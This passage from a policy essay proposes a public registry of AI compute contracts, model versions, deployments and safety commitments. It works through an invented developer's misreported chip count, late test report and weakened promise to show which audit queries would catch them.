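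| Model version | Developer's prefix and a number | Version it builds on, contracts used, date training ended, training computation, whether that exceeds each legal threshold | Method of calculation | Cluster operator, evaluators with access |
| Deployment | Developer's prefix and a number | Model version, date | Internal, customers, public | Customers and price lists, or embedded evaluators for internal use |
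| Commitment | Code and version number | Actor, trigger, action, deadline, exceptions, start date, version it replaces | "Will", "aims to", "may"; open, met, partly met, missed, withdrawn | Outside archives of the original document |
| Evidence | Code and hash of the document | Author, date, records it supports, redactions | Test report, audit, permit, invoice | The author, if independent |

Every record also names its publisher and the edition of the standard it follows. Most of the design choices respond to a failure in an older register or in companies' own documents:

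- The registry stamps the date it receives each record, because many aid organisations appear to refresh the dates on records they haven't changed.
- Publishers file new versions and never overwrite old ones, because AI developers replaced nine framework files without changing the address or version label.
- The buyer and seller share one contract code, because software can't trace aid through a charity that has two.
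- A publisher that withholds a value gives a reason from a codelist, because a blank in aid data can mean either a secret or an oversight.
- Sites have two power fields, because news reports put one Ohio lease at both 10 and 8 gigawatts.
- Model versions and deployments have separate records, because an American agency can switch to a new model without changing its inventory entry.
- Evidence has its own record, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about one risk but not with the evidence for it.
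- Each record names its edition of the standard, because the American definition of "high-impact" AI narrowed between two inventories.

The yes-or-no field for legal thresholds makes the developer state whether it crossed them, which the reported training computation alone may not show. Measurements are never exact, and McKernon and colleagues would accept any figure within 10% of an independent assessment. A developer that had used 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore report 9.5 × 10²⁵ and appear to be below the American threshold while staying within that tolerance.

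### Formats to reuse

The registry could identify organisations by their legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that many banks and investment funds already have. Nine US financial agencies adopted the LEI as a joint standard from 1 October 2026, though no company's reporting duties change until the agencies take further action (Federal Register, 2026). The same rule adopts the international date format, which puts the year first and avoids confusion between 3 April and 4 March.

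An LEI identifies a company but often not its owner. The *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the codes, counts 3.4 million records, only 4% of which link to a parent company. According to GLEIF's *Level 2 Data*, a company may omit this link if it has no parent, if its parent has no LEI, or for exceptional reasons. A developer could therefore lease chips through a subsidiary that has a valid LEI but no visible link to the developer.

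The registry would also have to make the code compulsory. Tesseract Academy (2026) found that all 981,355 entries in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's register have a field for an LEI, but that the register contains only 773 LEIs.

Compute contracts could use the Open Contracting Data Standard, which already covers buyers, suppliers, values, dates and amendments. Publishers can add extensions, and one for AI could cover the chip model, the number of chips and the site. But the standard is for public purchases, so a private lease would leave most of the tender fields empty. The standard's guide lists the buyer's and supplier's names among the fields for the most basic questions, but includes their codes only in its advanced criteria. An AI registry would need the codes from the start to match the two sides of a lease.

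For model versions, the closest equivalent is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. Security teams use SBOMs to check whether they depend on a faulty component. Two widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models.

CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives an example for an invented text-to-speech model. The file links the model to its training data and to the older model it came from. It also reports a test error rate of 3.2%, with an uncertainty range of 3.0% to 3.5%. A registry should copy both features. The example has no field for when the model became available, who supplied the chips or what the developer had promised.

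SPDX took years to negotiate. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how a working group considered 103 possible fields for AI models and datasets and kept 36. They found that the format could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information they examined in EU rules on registering and testing high-risk AI. It could not record who was involved in testing, which an auditor would need to know to confirm a test date.

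ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the required SPDX fields for a model as its supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time. A developer that only sells access to its model has no download location to give. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* defines the field for training details as free text, so a developer might leave out the FLOP figure, and software couldn't reliably extract it if it were included.

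In January, SPDX (2026) announced a trial release of SPDX 3.1 that adds hardware, supply chains, services and operations. Its supply-chain documentation describes logs that would follow a shipment of AI chips from the maker to the data centre. These logs would help the registry record deliveries, but it would still have to add leases and safety commitments itself.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has also published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI system's SBOM. One is a hash of the model file, which would change if the developer altered the model but kept its name. Another is a digital signature from the record's author, who may not be the model's producer. But the producer field contains a plain name. The model's "timestamp" can be either the date of its latest update or its official release date, so an auditor comparing a release with a test report couldn't tell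 which it was.

### Four records from an invented developer

Example Labs, the developer whose false record passed every format check, now files four records about the same model. They are in JSON, a text format that pairs each field with a value. For brevity, the example uses company names instead of LEIs and omits some required fields.

```json
{
  "computeContract": {
    "id": "CC-0418",
    "publisher": "Example Labs",
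    "type": "lease",
    "supplier": "Northfield Cloud",
    "customer": "Example Labs",
    "site": "DC-22",
    "chipModel": "Chip A",
    "chips": 12000,
    "start": "2026-11-01",
    "end": "2027-02-08",
    "price": { "withheld": "trade secret" }
  },
  "modelVersion": {
    "id": "EX-M12",
    "contracts": ["CC-0418"],
    "trainingEnded": "2027-02-08",
    "trainingFLOP": 9.4e25,
    "exceeds1e26": false,
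    "method": "hardware"
  },
  "deployment": {
    "id": "EX-D20",
    "modelVersion": "EX-M12",
    "type": "public",
    "date": "2027-03-01"
  },
  "commitment": {
    "id": "EX-P07",
    "version": 2,
    "supersedes": 1,
    "inForceFrom": "2027-02-20",
    "strength": "will",
    "trigger": { "event": "trainingEnded", "minimumFLOP": 5e25 },
    "action": "publish outside test report",
    "deadline": { "event": "publicDeployment", "daysBefore": 0 },
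    "exceptions": []
  }
}
```

Under the commitment, once Example Labs finishes training a model with at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it must publish an outside tester's report by the day it releases the model to the public. Version 1, which stays in the registry, required the report at least 30 days before the release.

A validator would accept all four records. The facts are the same as before. The model took 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the tests finished on 19 March, after the release.

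### Matching the two sides of a lease

To check the chip count, an auditor runs a query that groups the compute contracts by code. It lists every contract that only one side has filed, and every pair of records that differ in site, chip model, number of chips or dates.

Northfield Cloud has filed a record for CC-0418 with the same site and dates, but with 20,000 chips instead of 12,000. The 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Example Labs reported for training would be 40% of what 12,000 chips could perform at full speed, which is unremarkable. With Northfield's count, it is the same suspiciously low 24% as before.

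The auditor should ask both companies before accusing either. Northfield may have counted the chips in the contract while Example Labs counted those in operation, but then their status fields should differ too. If one count were exactly twice the other, the companies might have counted different units, since some products contain two processors. Neither explanation fits here if both records have the status "operating" and the same chip model.

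Example Labs could defeat the check by persuading Northfield to file 12,000 as well. Northfield would be taking a risk for a customer's benefit, and the chip maker's sales record might contradict its filing, but a cloud company that depends on one large customer might agree.

Splitting the lease is harder to detect. Example Labs signs for 12,000 chips, and a subsidiary signs for the other 8,000 under a separate contract. All four records of the two contracts are accurate and match, so the query finds nothing. The false statement is now in the model record, which leaves out the subsidiary's contract. To find it, an auditor would have to know that the two customers belong to the same group, and LEI records often don't show that.

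Longer leasing chains are even harder to trace. SPDX's supply-chain documentation describes visibility as limited beyond the first or second tier of suppliers. If Northfield leases chips to a reseller that leases them to Example Labs, Northfield may not know who uses them. Each reseller would need to file both its incoming and outgoing leases, as aid organisations do with money they pass on.

Some developers own their chips and data centres, so there is no separate owner to file the other record. The registry should mark these developers' records as unconfirmed until the chip maker or an auditor has checked them.

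### Comparing the release with the test report

The next query starts with each public deployment and finds every commitment that required a test report first. It then looks for an evidence record that covers the same model version and compares the dates. There are four for EX-M12:

| Date in 2027 | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Tests finished, according to the developer | Example Labs' evidence record |
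| 1 March | Public release | Deployment record |
| 19 March | Tests finished, according to the tester | The tester's evidence record |
| 22 March | Example Labs' evidence record arrived | The registry's stamp |

Software that used only the developer's dates would mark Example Labs' promise as kept with three days to spare. According to the tester's record, however, the report came 18 days after the release.

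Even if the tester had filed nothing, the registry's stamp would have raised a doubt. Example Labs claimed it had the report in February but didn't file the record until three weeks after the release. A late filing doesn't prove that the report was late, so the query should return "unproven" when the stamp is the only evidence. An honest company can avoid this result by filing the hash of its report before the release.

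A dishonest company could file the hash of an unfinished draft on 26 February. The hash of the final report wouldn't match, but the company could call the final report a revision. The registry should therefore require the company to publish the draft behind the first hash, or show it to an auditor, so that someone can check whether it contained any results.

Example Labs could also release the model to "customers" and call it a preview. The promise covers only public releases, so the query would miss a preview that anyone could buy. To prevent this, the codelist needs a definition, for example that a deployment is public if anyone can sign up. If the company used the model internally, it could file no deployment record, and outsiders would have nothing to compare.

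Swapping the model is harder to catch. The company could submit one version for testing, then retrain the model and release the result under the same code. If the tester recorded the hash of the model file, anyone with access to the released file could check whether its hash matches. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, only an evaluator inside the company could do this.

### Finding a promise that changed after its trigger

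For each commitment with more than one version, software can find the trigger date and list every later version that is weaker. "Weaker" needs a definition that a program can apply. It could mean a later deadline, a higher threshold, an added exception, a private report in place of a public one, or a change from "will" to "aims to" or "may".

Example Labs finished training on 8 February, which triggered version 1 of its promise. Version 2 took effect on 20 February and cut the required notice from 30 days to none.

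The change let the company release at least 27 days earlier. Even if the tests had finished on 26 February, version 1 would have delayed the release until 28 March. If they finished on 19 March, the tester's date, the earliest permitted release would have been 18 April. A reader who saw only version 2 would know that Example Labs had promised a report by the release date, but not that it had recently promised one a month before release.

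Example Labs may have had a good reason for the change, such as wanting to replace its older model quickly after finding a serious fault in it. No one can tell that from the query, so the registry should show the company's explanation next to the change. It should also treat the version in force on the date of the trigger as still governing that model, unless the company files a dated exception. Example Labs could then still promise less for its next model, but it couldn't change the terms for this one without filing an exception.

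The easiest way around this rule is to weaken the promise before the trigger. A company knows roughly when a training run will end, so Example Labs could have filed version 2 on 7 February, one day before the trigger. Extending the query to changes made in the 90 days before a trigger would catch this but would also flag many routine revisions.

Example Labs could also move the trigger by running a little more training after 20 February and reporting that as the end of the run. The lease ended on 8 February, so an auditor could ask which chips did the extra work, but the lab could plausibly answer that it did a few days of fine-tuning on a small cluster.

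The company could also weaken the promise without changing any structured field, by redefining "outside tester" in its framework to include a subsidiary. Software that checks only the fields would not detect this. A person would have to compare the old and new documents, so the registry needs the full text as well as the fields. Software would also miss the change if the company withdrew the promise and filed a softer one under a new code, unless the query treated a withdrawal after the trigger as a weakening.

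This audit also depends on the chip count. The trigger in the example is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Example Labs' false figure is above it. If the trigger had been 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure would have been below it, and the promise would have wrongly appeared not to apply.

### Coverage and random samples

All three audits can check only records that exist. To measure coverage, researchers can compare the registry with an independently compiled list, such as one of data centres identified from permits and satellite images.

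Suppose the registry has 50 sites. Researchers independently find 40, and 34 of those are in the registry, so coverage is

34 ÷ 40 = 85%

The share by power could be much lower. If the 40 sites total 12 gigawatts and the six missing ones account for 4.2, the registry covers only 65% of the capacity on the list.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many sites exist. If the registry's 50 sites are 85% of the total, then

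total sites ≈ 50 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 59

About nine sites are therefore missing from the registry. The researchers found six of them, so about three probably appear on neither list.

With only 40 sites to compare, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 71% to 93%, even if those sites were a random sample of all sites. They probably aren't, because a gigawatt campus is both easy to photograph and hard to leave out of a registry. Small sites are more likely to be missing from both lists, so the calculation will tend to overestimate the share of sites covered. The overestimate would be larger if the researchers had used the registry to find sites for their own list.

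Accuracy needs a different check. An auditor picks records at random and compares each with something outside the registry, such as an invoice or a training log. If a share p of all records is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n records is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% of records contain errors, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 100 records can therefore be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% with the same confidence would take 299 records without an error. If the auditor found two errors in the first 100, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

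Sampling measures common mistakes well but often misses rare lies. If a registry had 1,000 records and three were false, a sample of 100 would miss all three 73% of the time. The false records might also be the ones that matter most. An auditor should therefore check every large compute contract and every model near a legal threshold, and sample the rest. The auditor should draw the sample after the filing deadline, so publishers can't tidy only the records they expect someone to check.

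Automatic checks can't replace this work. In August 2026, GLEIF gave LEI data an average quality score of 99.99, based on 193 checks, even though 35% of the records had lapsed because nobody had renewed them. The score may be correct, since a lapsed record can follow every rule, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of whether companies' details are up to date.

An AI registry should copy GLEIF's system for challenging records. Anyone can challenge an LEI record, and GLEIF reports how many challenges lead to a change. In August it closed 3,990 challenges, after an average of five days, and 2,750 (69%) led to an update, although the summary in GLEIF's report puts the share at around 80%.

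### A small first version

The first version should ask mostly for information that large developers already publish under the state laws, such as release dates and safety frameworks. The main additions would be permanent codes, a few dates and the hashes of test reports. The compute fields can wait until cloud companies are ready to file too, because without their filings nobody could confirm a developer's chip count.

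| Stage | What publishers file | What auditors can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Organisations, model versions with the date training ended, a yes-or-no answer for each legal threshold, public deployments, every version of each commitment, dates and hashes of test reports | Compare releases with tests and find weakened promises |
| One year later | Sites, compute contracts from both sides with chip counts as ranges, training computation and method | Match leases and check the threshold answers |
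| Two years later | Internal deployments, sealed exact chip counts, high-stakes uses of each model | Check use inside companies and investigate close cases |

The date training ended isn't usually public, but it reveals little once the model is on sale, so developers could file it at release. Minor updates need even less detail. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer report only the name of a new version that isn't much more capable than the last one, but the audits would also require a date.

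The registry's staff could draft some of the first records. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that when a large software company tested SPDX's AI fields, researchers there filled in 40% of the fields for other companies' models from websites and public data feeds. A developer would probably find it easier to correct a draft than to start with an empty form.

Other standards also started small. In 2026, American and allied cybersecurity agencies replaced the minimum elements for software component lists that a US agency had published in 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* attributes the changes to advances in adoption, tools and uses. The LEI system began with basic identifying details for each company. GLEIF's *Taking the next step* describes the plan to add who owned each company from around the end of 2016.

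The later fields may never be added, or may be left empty. Ten years after that plan, only 4% of LEI records have a parent relationship, although many companies have no parent. The SPDX working group left deployment fields for a future version because the information was complicated to capture. Practitioners had asked for those fields by mid-2023, but that version was still a trial release in January 2026.

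An AI registry should therefore publish its first version with a list of the fields it will add later and their starting dates. Cloud companies and developers could then put shared contract codes in the leases they sign now, instead of trying to match thousands of old leases when compute records become compulsory.
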